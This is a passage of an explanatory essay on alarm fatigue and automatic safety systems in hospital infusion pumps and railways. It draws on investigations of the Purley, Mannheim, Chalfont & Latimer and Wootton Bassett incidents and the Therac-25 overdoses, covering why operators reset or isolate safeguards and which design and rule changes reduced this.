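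When danger is rare, the absence of a warning nearly always means there is no danger. In the first pump example, 94,915 infusions produce no warning, and only ten of them, or about one in 9,500, are dangerous. Nurses therefore have very good reason to trust a silent pump, but that trust does not protect the ten patients whose infusions are dangerous. The three fentanyl overdoses that HSSIB investigated were also dangerous infusions that produced no warning.

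In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students almost never intervened without an alarm as long as silence was right at least 86 percent of the time. They were more careful when they could check, though this depended on how reliable silence was. They checked hardly any silent cases when silence was right 98 percent of the time, but about 40 percent when it was right 93 percent of the time. Under the heavier workload, that 40 percent dropped to about 9 percent. Busy people may therefore ignore more alarms and also trust silence more.

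The number of false alarms had no clear effect on how much these students trusted silence. Some other experiments have found that false alarms weaken trust in both alarms and silence, so researchers have not settled how separate the two kinds of trust are.

### Alarm loads in hospitals

Dose warnings are a small part of what nurses hear from infusion pumps. A pump also gives an operational alarm when a blocked tube, air in the line or another problem interrupts a running infusion. *Quantifying the Impact of Infusion Alerts and Alarms on Nursing Workflows* (Yu, Obuseh and DeLaurentis, 2021) analysed 745,641 infusions at four US hospitals. Of these, 28.7 percent had at least one operational alarm and 2.1 percent had a warning about the programmed dose. Nurses who run a pump outside its drug library avoid the dose warnings but not the operational alarms, which occurred in 31 percent of those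 infusions.

Larger counts give similar results. Armistead, Giuliano and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating IV smart pump infusions and alarms in health systems*, examined more than 62 million infusions at 107 US hospitals over two years. About 30 percent of the infusions had an alarm, and those averaged 3.5 alarms each. Vitoux (2018), in *Benchmark for frequency and duration of infusion pump alarms*, reported 987,240 alarms from 11,410 pumps in 60 days, or about 1.4 per pump per day.

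Individual nurses can receive many more warnings than these averages. In the neonatal unit that Melton and colleagues studied, for example, 17 percent of infusions produced most of the dose warnings.

Most operational alarms are probably correct, unlike warnings about harmless doses, because the pump usually has stopped or soon will. But a correct alarm can still be useless. A nurse who has just opened the pump's door to change the tubing already knows it is open. Yu and colleagues also found that 8 percent of alarms took more than four minutes to resolve. The pump logs cannot show whether the nurse had stopped noticing the alarm, was busy with another patient, or was at the bedside trying to fix the fault.

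Monitors for heart rate, breathing and other vital signs add more alarms. Glover, Vitoux and colleagues (2018) say in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* that the most critically ill patients can have as many as 45 alarms an hour from all their devices. Many of these need no response. Yu and colleagues cite a study of patients under anaesthesia in which 64 percent of monitor alarms were clinically irrelevant.

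Alarm fatigue can be fatal. Glover and colleagues, who work for the pump manufacturer B. Braun, warn that it can cause staff to respond late or not at all to an alarm that matters. Yu and colleagues note that badly implemented alarm systems have contributed to some patients' deaths. But attributing a particular death to alarm fatigue is difficult, because an investigator would have to establish that staff missed the alarm, that a prompt response would have saved the patient, and that earlier needless alarms caused staff to miss it.

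### Reflex acknowledgement and the Purley collision

In British train cabs, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn can produce alarm fatigue even when all its warnings are correct. Many signals have four displays: green means clear, double yellow is an early caution, single yellow means the next signal is red, and red means stop. The same horn sounds for every display except green, and the driver cancels it with the same button each time. A driver following another train on a busy line may press the button at one signal after another without needing to brake hard at any of them.

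On 4 March 1989, a train from Littlehampton ran past a red signal at Purley, south of London, and hit the back of another train that was crossing onto its track. Five people died and 88 needed hospital treatment. The Department of Transport's *Report on the Collision that occurred on 4th March 1989 at Purley* (1990) concluded that the driver had passed a double yellow and then a single yellow without braking, and must have cancelled the Automatic Warning System (AWS) warning at both.

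The driver remembered neither signal and believed that he had not cancelled the AWS. If he had left the horn sounding, the brakes would have come on automatically, but the guard noticed no braking before the final emergency application. Engineers found no fault in the signals or the AWS equipment that could explain the accident. The driver saw the red signal too late to stop. It was visible from about 293 metres, and a train like his needed about 990 metres to stop from 80 miles an hour.

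Another driver, who had passed the same signal at danger in 1984, told the inquiry that he had cancelled the AWS at a series of double yellows and failed to register that the last caution was a single yellow. He said that repeatedly resetting the AWS had become an almost automatic reaction. In 1986 a third driver had met single yellows that kept changing to double yellow as he approached. He reset the AWS at the next single yellow and kept going, but that signal did not change.

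Reflex acknowledgement explains why AWS did not stop the train at Purley, but not why drivers passed this particular signal so often. The inspector suggested that drivers relaxed because they could see the preceding yellow signal from far away, and that the short view of the red then surprised them. British Rail added a repeater signal in September 1989 to give earlier notice of the red.

The driver pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 1990, but the Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in 2007. Cornerstone Barristers' case summary, *R v Morgan* (2018), says the court had evidence that five other trains had passed the signal at danger, one of them after his conviction. That later incident means the repeater did not completely solve the problem.

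The Purley inspector wanted automatic train protection on all high-speed and busy lines because a driver cannot cancel it and carry on too fast. Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud (2021) make a similar recommendation to the Canadian government in *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems*. They argue that automatic braking should respond to an unsafe situation rather than to a driver's failure to acknowledge a warning.

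### Unnecessary braking at speed restrictions

TPWS partly meets that recommendation, because its speed traps work whether or not the driver has acknowledged a warning. Britain has these traps before about 1,150 permanent speed restrictions, such as those on sharp curves. But a safe approach speed depends on the train and the site, so a trap with one fixed setting sometimes brakes a train whose driver would have slowed down in time.

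*The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (Train Protection Strategy Group, 2015) reports that TPWS braked trains at these restrictions an average of 59 times a month in 2004 and 2005, and 36 times a month in the two years to October 2014. The group, which represents the British rail industry, attributes the 39 percent fall to drivers learning where the troublesome sites were and approaching them more slowly.

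Thirty-six false interventions a month is very few for a national network, so the volume of warnings is unlikely to cause alarm fatigue here. Low trust could cause it, because correct interventions are also rare, and a driver who feels the brakes come on may assume that TPWS is wrong again. The false interventions come to 432 a year, while British trains passed signals at danger only 291 times in 2014. This comparison is rough, since TPWS also correctly brakes some trains that then stop before the red signal, and not every signal has TPWS.

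The group was concerned that this might encourage drivers to reset the equipment and continue after passing a red signal. In an earlier analysis, it had concluded that unnecessary braking at speed restrictions would have to fall by more than half to make a significant difference. The actual fall was smaller, and a plan to remove the equipment from up to 400 curves achieved little because few qualified for an exemption.

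Changing the equipment worked better at buffer stops, the barriers at the end of a track. In 2007, Network Rail, which runs the British rail network, began adjusting TPWS at 660 of them so that a train could approach from 50 metres away with its speedometer showing 10 miles an hour. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group, this greatly reduced brake applications and kept most of the safety benefit.

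### Better warnings and stricter rules

Hospitals can similarly remove dose limits that produce many pointless warnings, as one children's hospital did when it cleaned up its drug library. Operational alarms may also have few enough causes to manage. Armistead and colleagues found that the four most common types made up 81.8 percent of all pump alarms. Yu and colleagues cite a neonatal unit where alarm fatigue decreased and staff reacted faster after the unit introduced central monitoring of its pumps and changed the ward environment.

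Another option is to replace the single alarm with graded warnings that show how likely the danger is. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which such warnings significantly improved people's decisions when they had no other information to check. A graded pump warning might distinguish a dose 10 percent over the limit from one ten times the limit, so a nurse wouldn't have to work out the difference from the numbers on the screen.

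Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule that operators respond to every alarm when the alarms have a low PPV and can't be checked quickly, but missing a real danger would be disastrous. Airline pilots normally follow such a rule when their collision-avoidance system gives an alert. The rule would be much harder to apply on a ward where one patient's equipment sounds 45 times an hour, because a nurse who fully answered every alarm would have little time for anything else.

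## Restarting after an automatic stop

A train that has passed a red signal and stopped is safe only while it stands still. Before restarting, the driver is supposed to work out why the brakes came on and call the signaller, whose panel shows where the other trains are. A driver who resets and continues skips that check.

The cause of an automatic stop is harder to find than the cause of a dose warning on an infusion pump, because the pump shows the nurse the dose that triggered the warning. In many cabs, the driver sees only a flashing light and has to work out why the train stopped, which is hard for a driver who has just misread a signal.

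### Mannheim, 2014

On the evening of 1 August 2014, a freight train from Duisburg approached Mannheim's main station on the track normally used in the opposite direction. Bridge damage had kept the usual track closed since 1989. The freight train's signals were on the left of this track, but on the right inside the station.

While stopped for about three minutes at the station's entry signal, the driver phoned the colleague who was about to relieve him. His next signal, on the right, was red because the signallers wanted to let in a EuroCity passenger train first. He slowed to about 4 kilometres an hour, so he had probably seen a red signal, either his own or the one to its left. Then the left-hand signal cleared for the passenger train, and he mistook it for his own and accelerated.

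The driver passed his red signal at 16 kilometres an hour. The train protection system, PZB, applied the brakes, and the train stopped 21 metres further on. The data recorder shows that he pressed the release button about a second before the train stopped. The train stood for 23 seconds while air refilled the brake pipe, then set off again.

The freight train then passed two more stop signals on the right, while the corresponding signals on the left showed proceed for the passenger train. One signaller saw the track sections light up red on his panel and at first thought it was a fault. When the next section lit up, about 20 seconds before the collision, he radioed the driver and shouted at him to stop. The driver applied the emergency brake, but too late. The freight locomotive hit the side of the passenger train at about 30 kilometres an hour and overturned two coaches. Four passengers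 were seriously injured and 34 slightly injured, and the damage came to about 2.3 million euros.

The Eisenbahn-Unfalluntersuchungsstelle des Bundes found no fault in the signals, the track magnets or the train. The driver told investigators that he had thought the braking was an error and had not thought he had passed a signal. They concluded that he probably blamed the way he had used the vigilance button, which drivers press to acknowledge caution signals. That explanation fitted what he believed he had seen, because he had pressed the button a second before the brakes came on, and PZB also stops a train if the driver acknowledges a caution signal incorrectly.

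The rules may have encouraged this mistake. German drivers must call the signaller after any PZB stop, but they need a written order to continue only if they have passed a main or shunting signal at danger. Otherwise, the signaller's spoken consent is enough. The investigators thought this could lead drivers to regard the other stops as minor and skip the call. But a driver who has misread a signal will regard the stop as minor, and only the call would correct the misreading.

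After an automatic stop, a driver's confidence that the signal was clear is a poor guide to whether it was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers read a million signals as clear and are wrong about ten of them. The equipment stops all ten of those trains, along with five whose drivers read the signal correctly. A driver who remembers a clear signal is almost certain to be right before any stop but probably wrong after one, even if the memory is just as vivid, because ten of the 15 stopped trains passed a red signal.

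The driver restarted the train even though his training in 2013 and 2014 had covered both PZB stops and running on the opposite track. He had only five and a half hours between shutting down the locomotive that morning and starting it again, although the law required at least ten hours' rest. The investigators considered the short break less important.

They recommended more training but doubted it could prevent every such restart. They also asked railway companies to examine changes to the equipment, such as a lock that holds the train for a limited time after a PZB stop, or an automatic call to the signaller. The lock would give the driver time to think and remove the temptation to save a few seconds, but it would not force him to call the signaller.

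A one-minute hold like the one in Britain's TPWS would have delayed the restart at Mannheim by roughly another half-minute. The passenger train was 257 metres long and travelling at about 36 kilometres an hour, so it needed about 26 seconds to pass any one point. The delay might have prevented the collision even if the driver had learned nothing from it, though the passenger train was due to stop at the platform and could have been slowing down.

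### Purley, 2006

*Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (RAIB, 2007), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a similar mistake on 18 August 2006 that caused no injuries. It was unrelated to the 1989 collision near the same station.

A freight train with 18 empty wagons had backed out of a yard into platform 4. The driver stopped 12.9 metres short of his signal, which hung above the track, and could not see it from there. He could see the signal for platform 5, at eye level to his right, and when it turned green for a passenger train he moved off. TPWS stopped him 35 metres past his own red signal. The passenger train's driver had also set off, but saw the danger and stopped before leaving the platform.

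The freight driver knew that TPWS had applied the brakes, but he thought the activation was false. He had experienced two earlier activations at Purley that he also considered false, and RAIB could not establish what caused them. Expecting another, he had pressed the train stop override on his way out of the yard. On a freight train, the override suppresses the train stop for up to 60 seconds. It had expired before he reached the signal; if it had still been active, TPWS would not have stopped him.

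The driver restarted well within a minute by removing the reverser key, which activates the cab controls, and putting it back. This shut the cab down and cleared the brake demand without the usual wait. RAIB found that other freight drivers used the same shortcut. The train then damaged a set of points that the signaller had set for the passenger train. The signaller had no direct radio link to the freight locomotive, so he turned the next signal red. The driver stopped there, about 1.5 kilometres beyond the signal he had passed.

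This driver had 36 years' experience and had never passed a signal at danger before. Another driver had misread the same pair of signals in 2002, and TPWS stopped him too, but he did not drive on.

The same freight company, EWS, had two other cases in 2006. At Newport, the driver did not notice the TPWS light and never considered that the system might have stopped him. At Reading, the driver realised that he had passed a red signal but drove on because he believed he needed to move the train somewhere safer. A clearer display might have helped at Newport and Purley, but the Reading driver needed to know that moving was more dangerous than staying put.

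### Chalfont & Latimer, 2020

Drivers have continued to make this mistake. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss, Chalfont & Latimer station* (2021) describes a Chiltern Railways passenger train that passed a red signal at just under 60 miles an hour on London Underground's Metropolitan line. A raised arm beside the track struck the train's tripcock, a lever that triggered the emergency brake. The train stopped about 530 metres short of a junction.

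The driver reset the tripcock about five seconds after stopping and set off four seconds later. He ran through one set of points without noticing, felt a kick at the next, and braked. His train stopped about 23 metres from a London Underground train standing in the station.

RAIB concluded that the driver had probably missed the signals because of fatigue. Doctors later diagnosed sleep apnoea, which had been disturbing his sleep. He said he had thought the stop was spurious, perhaps caused by high ballast or an animal hitting the lever.

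His explanation was reasonable for most of the network he drove on. Chiltern's trains kept their tripcocks active on national rail routes, where signals had no trackside arms to strike them, so every activation there was false. Drivers reported more than 100 of these a year. On the Metropolitan line, though, the same stop could mean the train had just passed a red signal.

Chiltern could have corrected this in training, but its written test on the London Underground rules had no question about tripcocks. The driver had also restarted without permission after a TPWS stop in 2007 and an automatic train protection stop in 2015.

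After a driver resets the tripcock on one of London Underground's own trains, the train cannot exceed 10 miles an hour for three minutes. The Chiltern train lacked this equipment. At 10 miles an hour, it would have reached the junction in about two minutes, so the limit would still have applied there. The driver would have had more time to notice the points, and the train would have needed less distance to stop. This kind of limit is useful because it works even when the driver has misunderstood why the train stopped.

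RAIB recommended that Chiltern review the risks of resetting train protection equipment on London Underground lines. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the Office of Rail and Road, marks that recommendation as closed.

### How often drivers restart without permission

According to the Train Protection Strategy Group, by the end of 2014 TPWS had stopped 929 trains that had passed a signal at danger. In 41 of those cases (4.4 percent), the driver reset TPWS and continued.

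The rate of restarts seems to have fallen. Thirty of the 41 restarts happened by the end of 2008, and the other 11 in the next six years. From 2005 to 2014, TPWS stopped trains after a signal passed at danger about 73 times a year on average. If that average also held from 2009 to 2014, drivers restarted after roughly 2.5 percent of stops in that period, compared with about 6 percent before. The estimate is rough because there were so few cases.

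British trains passed signals at danger 306 times in 2024/25, 6 percent more than the year before, according to RSSB, the rail industry's safety body. We can't tell from this total whether restarts after an automatic stop have also increased, because it includes trains whose drivers applied the brakes themselves.

The count of 41 covers only restarts after a signal passed at danger, which signallers can usually detect because the train appears in a section it should not have entered. Stops at speed restrictions and buffer stops are easier to hide. RSSB estimated in the 2000s that TPWS had applied the brakes about three times as often as drivers correctly reported.

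Drivers have reasons not to report a stop, since the call delays the train and the report can lead to an investigation or disciplinary action. One operator began checking its trains' data recorders daily for TPWS and AWS braking, and unreported cases fell almost to zero. The operator stressed that an error would not automatically lead to discipline. The German investigators warned companies to think carefully before punishing drivers for PZB stops, since a driver who reports one is following the rules, even if the driver's mistake caused the stop.

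### A clearer cab display

The original TPWS panel made it hard for a driver to tell why the train had stopped. The same red light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, the train had crossed a speed trap too fast, or the driver had responded late to the AWS horn. There was no distinct sound for passing a red signal. In some cabs the panel was outside the driver's normal field of view, and the light went out when the brakes released.

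When one operator first ran TPWS scenarios on a simulator, some drivers did not realise TPWS had stopped them. Others shut down the desk and reopened it, pressed the train stop override, or isolated the equipment. When the signaller asked whether they had isolated TPWS, drivers commonly replied that they hadn't but would go and do it now. The Train Protection Strategy Group thought these drivers often knew the rules but did not recognise when the rules applied.

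RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS*, completed in 2007, tested a prototype control unit designed to make the cause of a brake demand clearer. In simulation, the share of brake demands that drivers diagnosed correctly rose from an average of 65 percent to 92 percent.

This is good evidence that the old display caused many of the wrong diagnoses, but unauthorised restarts might not fall by the same proportion. Some drivers misdiagnose a stop but still call the signaller, and some, like the driver at Reading, understand the stop and move anyway.

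RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*, a follow-up project that ended in 2009, compared several panels. The preferred design has three indicators and gives a spoken warning when the train has passed a red signal or gone too fast. With this panel, the driver also can't release the brakes by switching the desk off and on, as the freight driver at Purley had done. The industry made the panel compulsory on new trains, where it added very little to the cost.

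An industry working group concluded that the change was not reasonably practicable for existing trains, meaning its cost was out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Researchers had recommended a simpler two-indicator panel for these trains, but each company could decide whether to fit it.

The Strategy Group's later figures show that such a calculation justifies little spending. The group estimated that the collisions and derailments TPWS could influence still caused harm equivalent to 0.66 deaths a year. It valued each death at £1.8 million and added a similar amount for damage, so removing all of that risk would justify spending about £2.4 million a year, and a new panel would remove only part of it. However, the estimate assumed that the industry had largely solved the problem of unauthorised restarts, so it probably understated the benefit of a panel designed to prevent them.

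Newer German displays show when a magnet at a stop signal has caused the braking. The Mannheim investigators welcomed this but warned that if the message did not appear, a driver might conclude that the stop was unimportant and skip the call.

### The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

The same problem had occurred in medicine two decades earlier. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays, gave massive overdoses to six patients. At least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

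When the machine detected a problem, it stopped in one of two ways. A "treatment suspend" required the operator to reset the machine completely. A "treatment pause" kept all the settings, and the operator could resume by pressing the P key, for "proceed". The machine allowed this up to five times before it required a full reset.

When the machine paused, the screen usually showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Most pauses were harmless. Often the beam was a little weak, and the operator could press P to finish the treatment. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 such malfunctions on some days. Another operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

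In July 1985 in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, and the machine paused again with the same message. After the fifth pause it required a full reset. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal single treatment.

In March 1986 in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed X-rays instead of electrons and quickly corrected the entry. A software error left the machine in a dangerous mix of the two settings. It fired, then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received far too little radiation. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed P to resume, the machine fired again while he was trying to get up, and he died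 five months later.

Faults in the machine, not the P key, caused these overdoses. At Tyler, the first burst gave the patient a massive dose before the operator had any decision to make. But the key made it easy to expose a patient again before anyone had found out what was wrong.

The Therac-25 operators were also worse informed than the train drivers. At Mannheim and Purley, the driver could have discovered his mistake by calling the signaller. The Therac-25 screen supported the wrong explanation because it showed little or no dose, which is a good reason to continue a treatment. Checking the screen again a minute later would not have helped, so the operators needed evidence from somewhere else, such as the patient or an independent measurement of the dose.

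The manufacturer eventually agreed to change the machine so that any interruption involving the dose measurement would suspend treatment instead of pausing it. Operators had to enter all the treatment settings again before restarting. This made common, harmless interruptions slower to clear, but it removed the one-key restart for the faults most likely to hide an overdose.

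## Switching a safeguard off to keep working

A driver who resets and continues leaves the train protection working, so it can still stop the train at the next red signal. Isolation disconnects the equipment, and the train runs without it until somebody reconnects it.

Railways let crews isolate a safeguard because a fault in it could otherwise strand the train. On the steam locomotive Tangmere, an electrically powered valve keeps air in the brake pipe. The control unit for the two British systems, AWS and TPWS, applies the brakes by cutting the power to this valve, which lets the air out. If the control unit fails and the power goes off, the brakes also come on and stay on. The crew can then open an isolating valve, which locks the first valve in place so that it no longer affects the brakes.

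British rules let the driver of a train in service isolate AWS only if it is defective or cannot work with the equipment on that line. The driver must first stop and contact the signaller.

An operator who dismisses a warning is deciding about one event, and usually has some evidence about it. A nurse who overrides a dose warning can see the dose and the patient. Isolating the safeguard, which means switching it off, also cancels warnings about dangers that have not yet appeared, and the operator cannot judge those in advance.

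The extra risk on any one journey is small, so people can easily get used to taking it. Suppose a train needs an automatic stop once in every 10,000 hours of running (an invented figure). A crew that isolates the equipment for a three-hour journey has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of needing it. Nearly every such journey ends safely, which makes the practice look harmless. But over 1,000 such journeys, the chance of needing the equipment at least once is about one in four.

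### Wootton Bassett, 2015

On 7 March 2015, the steam locomotive Tangmere was pulling 13 coaches from Bristol towards Southend on a charter run by West Coast Railways. The driver had more than 50 years' railway experience. Condensation from a steam leak and exhaust from the locomotive obscured his view through the windscreen, so he was driving with his head out of the side window.

At about 5.24 pm the train approached a caution signal near Wootton Bassett at 59 miles an hour. Just before the signal, it passed a magnet that warned of a temporary speed restriction of 85 miles an hour. The train was already limited to 75, so the restriction made no difference, but the driver still had to acknowledge the AWS horn within 2.7 seconds. He took 4.1 seconds, and the brakes came on.

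The driver should have let the train stop and then called the signaller. Instead he indicated to the fireman that AWS had applied the brakes, expecting him to open the isolating valve. The fireman crossed the cab and opened it. The brakes released about 12 seconds after they had come on, by which time the train had slowed by 8 miles an hour.

During those 12 seconds, the train also passed the AWS magnet for the caution signal. The horn sounded again, and this time the driver pressed the button within half a second. He thought he had received only one warning, for the speed restriction. Track staff had mistakenly put the restriction's warning board between the signal and its magnet, so he probably saw the board as the second warning sounded. He was concentrating on releasing the brakes and did not see the signal.

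The next signal, about two kilometres further on, was red and had two TPWS speed traps. The train crossed the first at 52 miles an hour, below its threshold of 65. It crossed the second, about 350 metres before the signal, at 53, above the threshold of 45. The control unit correctly sent a braking command, but the isolating valve was still open, so the brakes did not apply.

The driver braked when he saw the red signal, no more than about 230 metres away. The train stopped 550 metres past the signal, across the junction. A passenger train from Swansea to London had cleared the junction about 44 seconds before Tangmere passed the signal. Nobody was hurt.

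The Rail Accident Investigation Branch estimated that the train had needed up to 770 metres to stop. If TPWS had applied the brakes at the second speed trap, the train would have stopped about 420 metres past the signal. It would still have blocked part of the junction, but not the line from Swansea, which was about 470 metres past the signal. A working TPWS would therefore have made a collision with the passenger train impossible.

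That margin of about 50 metres depended on this train's brakes. The investigators calculated that a train with brakes that only just met the required standard would have blocked the line from Swansea, even with TPWS working, if it had crossed the trap at 55 miles an hour.

Letting the first brake application stop the train would have left a much larger margin before the red signal, which was more than two kilometres away. At the braking rate it later achieved, the train needed about one kilometre to stop from 59 miles an hour. AWS had applied the brakes because of a speed restriction that did not affect the train, but stopping would also have protected it from the red signal, which the driver did not yet know about.

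### Why the crew opened the valve

The driver missed the first warning partly because Tangmere's horn was hard to hear. The horn was specified at 90 to 95 decibels, and investigators measured up to 91 decibels of background noise in the cab of another steam locomotive. British guidance recommends that alarms be at least 15 decibels louder than the background, which here would mean 106, but the standard for AWS horns allowed no more than 95. Witnesses said most other steam locomotives had louder air or vacuum horns.

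The engineer who reviewed Tangmere's installation in 2003 noted that the horn was "not considered sufficiently loud to be audible under certain driving conditions", but found that it complied with the standard. He later explained that he had no firm evidence either way, because nobody had yet tested the system with the locomotive in steam. The restorers had added a flashing orange light to supplement the horn, but a driver leaning out of the window could miss it, and its flashes could blend with the light from the firebox.

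The crew also wanted to avoid a delay. A heavy steam train is slow to get moving again, and the driver expected a stop to hold up other trains. Before TPWS, a driver could cancel an AWS brake application at any time without stopping. The newer control unit holds the brakes on for 59 seconds, and since 2008 the rules have required the driver to stop and call the signaller. These changes made it harder to ignore a single intervention, but they may also have made isolation more tempting, because a late press of the button now delayed the train by several minutes.

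Neither man fully understood that opening the valve would also disable TPWS. They thought they were cancelling one unnecessary brake application. They had little reason to think otherwise, since the horn and displays in the cab kept working.

Opening the valve had almost certainly become accepted practice among some of Tangmere's crews. People in the cab had opened it twice earlier that day at the Bristol depot, after the outbound driver missed warnings at low speed. West Coast Railways had recorder data for only three earlier days on the main line, and on two of them crews had used the valve to release the brakes during passenger service. Nobody knew why the company had kept the data for those days, so they may not be typical. Witnesses' estimates of how often crews opened the valve ranged from nearly every journey to two or three times in several years.

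### Seals, recorders and inspectors

The designers had tried to discourage misuse. A seal on the isolating valve was supposed to break when anyone opened the valve, so that the next examiner would notice. But crews also had to open it for legitimate reasons, such as when another locomotive towed Tangmere, so broken seals became normal. Most of the crew members investigators interviewed had never seen the valve sealed. Examiners didn't record the seal numbers, so a replacement could hide that someone had broken the original.

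The data recorder should also have revealed the practice. Its channel for the isolating valve had been broken for almost 11 months, but the investigators identified the bypasses from other channels, which showed the brakes releasing while the control unit was still commanding them to apply. West Coast Railways could have done the same, but it examined recorder data only after incidents.

The valve's position behind the driver's seat was another weakness. The standard required isolating devices to be out of the driver's reach from the driving position, but it did not cover the possibility of a fireman opening one for the driver. Tangmere's reviewer had accepted the position because the valve had a seal and steam locomotives normally carried an inspector. By 2015 nobody was checking the seals effectively, and the company had stopped sending an inspector on every trip.

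Knowing the rules is not always enough to stop someone from switching off a safeguard. Seven months later, near Doncaster, TPWS stopped another West Coast Railways steam locomotive. While the driver was on the radio to the signaller with his back to the controls, the fireman switched the AWS and TPWS equipment off and on again, which cleared the brake demand. He then released the brakes and opened the throttle. The driver felt the train move and stopped it. The fireman said he knew he should not have done it, but had wanted to save time.

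The rail regulator then banned the company from running steam trains until it fitted them with an effective way to prevent such interference. In February 2016 it banned all the company's main-line trains, because it doubted that the directors were managing safety properly. It lifted that ban in March after the company promised changes, including inspectors on most steam charters and a trial of cameras in the cab. The company had also begun recording seal numbers and checking recorder data routinely.

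RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* lists all five of the investigation's recommendations as implemented by December 2019, based on what the organisations concerned told the regulator. A standard introduced in 2015 requires new or upgraded equipment to keep the brakes on if someone switches the control unit off and back on, so the method used near Doncaster would not work on it.

### Southall, 1997

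A train running with its AWS isolated had already been in a far worse crash in 1997, at Southall in west London, which killed seven people and injured 139. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Southall rail crash report* says the official inquiry found driver error to be the immediate cause. An attempt to prosecute the driver for manslaughter had failed.

The isolation still matters despite the finding of driver error, because AWS exists to alert a driver who misses a caution signal. A working AWS might not have prevented the crash, because drivers can cancel the horn by reflex, as one did at Purley in 1989. But with AWS isolated, the driver had to notice every signal without its help. The express that derailed in Taiwan in 2018 was also running with its train protection switched off.

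At Wootton Bassett, the train needed the protection little more than a minute after the fireman opened the valve. If the protection stays off until a depot can repair a fault, the train passes many more signals without it. A train that keeps running after a genuine fault therefore needs a limit on how far it can go, or some other protection in the meantime.

### Infusions outside the drug library

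Bypassing the safeguard is even easier on many infusion pumps, because the nurse can choose a basic mode that doesn't use the drug library or its dose limits.

Using basic mode instead of the drug library also removes the check on later changes. Suppose a nurse starts a drug in basic mode at 13 millilitres an hour. Three hours later, another nurse means to raise the rate to 15 but types 150. The pump will deliver 150 without a dose warning. If the first nurse had used the library and overridden a soft-limit warning, the pump would still have checked the second nurse's entry.

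How often staff run infusions outside the library varies widely. In the Cincinnati neonatal unit, Melton and colleagues found that nurses started 13 percent of infusions in basic mode. At the two English trusts that Sutherland and colleagues studied, staff ran about 55 percent of infusions without dose checking. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues reported library use of roughly 65 to 80 percent in the first year of a new system. Staff at UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco, reported in a proposal that library use on one type of pump was only 19.5 percent over three months. ISMP, the medication safety organisation, recommends more than 95 percent.

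Some nurses bypass the pump's drug library because it doesn't contain the drug they need, much as a train crew might isolate broken equipment. Others do so because the limits are too strict or the menus are slow and confusing. The review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital where pharmacists and nurses could see immediately when someone bypassed the library. Its six intensive care units reached 100 percent library use, while other departments bypassed the library 34 percent of the time. The hospital changed some limits that it found too restrictive.

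The Joint Commission opens its 2021 alert with the example of a health worker on a busy ward who bypasses an infusion pump's drug library, types the wrong rate and seriously injures a patient. The alert also cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the pump or its library accounted for about 10 percent of infusion errors and policy violations. This figure doesn't show how often a bypass led to a wrong dose, because the study could count the bypass itself as a violation.

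When hospitals tighten dose limits, they need to consider that nurses may bypass the drug library more often. If nurses make mistakes equally often with and without the library, the share of dangerous doses that the pumps detect is the share of infusions run through the library multiplied by the detection rate there. For example, if nurses use the library for 87 percent of infusions and its limits detect 80 percent of the dangerous doses among them, the pumps detect about 70 percent of all dangerous doses. If stricter limits raised the detection rate to 90 percent but annoyed enough nurses to reduce library use to 75 percent, the pumps would detect about 68 percent.

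The Joint Commission recommends pumps that open in library mode by default and make it obvious when a nurse has left it. It also advises hospitals to track bypasses and encourage staff to report the problems that cause them, such as drugs missing from the library. But its accreditation standards do not require hospitals to use dose checking.

### Raising library use at a children's hospital

In 2019 a specialist children's hospital in the United States set out to raise its use of dose checking from 46 to 75 percent of infusions by October 2022. *Optimizing the Use of Dose Error Reduction Software on Intravenous Infusion Pumps* (Hughes, Cole and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team updated the drug library, trained staff and sent each unit reports on its own library use. The team made these changes in eight rounds over 25 months and checked the results every week.

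Library use rose to 78 percent, while warnings fell from 15.9 to 3.9 per 100 infusions. Most of that drop came in the first round, which brought warnings down to 6.4. AHRQ PSNet's *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (2024), a summary from the US government's healthcare research agency, reports that updating the library produced both the largest increase in use and the largest decrease in warnings.

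Pumps check doses only for infusions run through the library, so running more infusions through it should have increased the number of warnings, other things being equal. If the hospital counted warnings against all infusions, they fell from about 35 to 5 per 100 infusions run through the library. This is good evidence that a hospital that starts with a poor library can increase dose checking and reduce alarm fatigue at the same time.

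The study by Hughes and colleagues is weaker evidence that patients became safer, because they measured library use and warnings, not medication errors or injuries. A library can produce fewer warnings because its limits fit normal practice better, or because they are so wide that they miss dangerous doses. The study also had no comparison hospital, although a gradual outside trend is less likely to explain a large change in the first round.

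### Programming the pump from the patient's record

Hospitals can also make the drug library harder to bypass by connecting their pumps to the electronic patient record. *TJC Offers Tips to Boost Smart Infusion Pump Safety* describes how the nurse scans a staff badge, the medication label and the pump. The record system then fills in the pump's settings, including the patient's weight, and the nurse checks them before starting the infusion. Howlett (2020) reports that an Irish children's intensive care unit has had a drug library connected to electronic infusion orders since 2012.

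Every order sent by automatic programming has a matching library entry, so the nurse no longer has to choose between the library and basic mode. The nurse also cannot pick the wrong drug from the menu, an error that dose limits mostly missed in the Helsinki tests. If the record held the right concentration, automatic programming could also have prevented the hydromorphone overdose that ISMP described, in which the nurse typed the wrong one.

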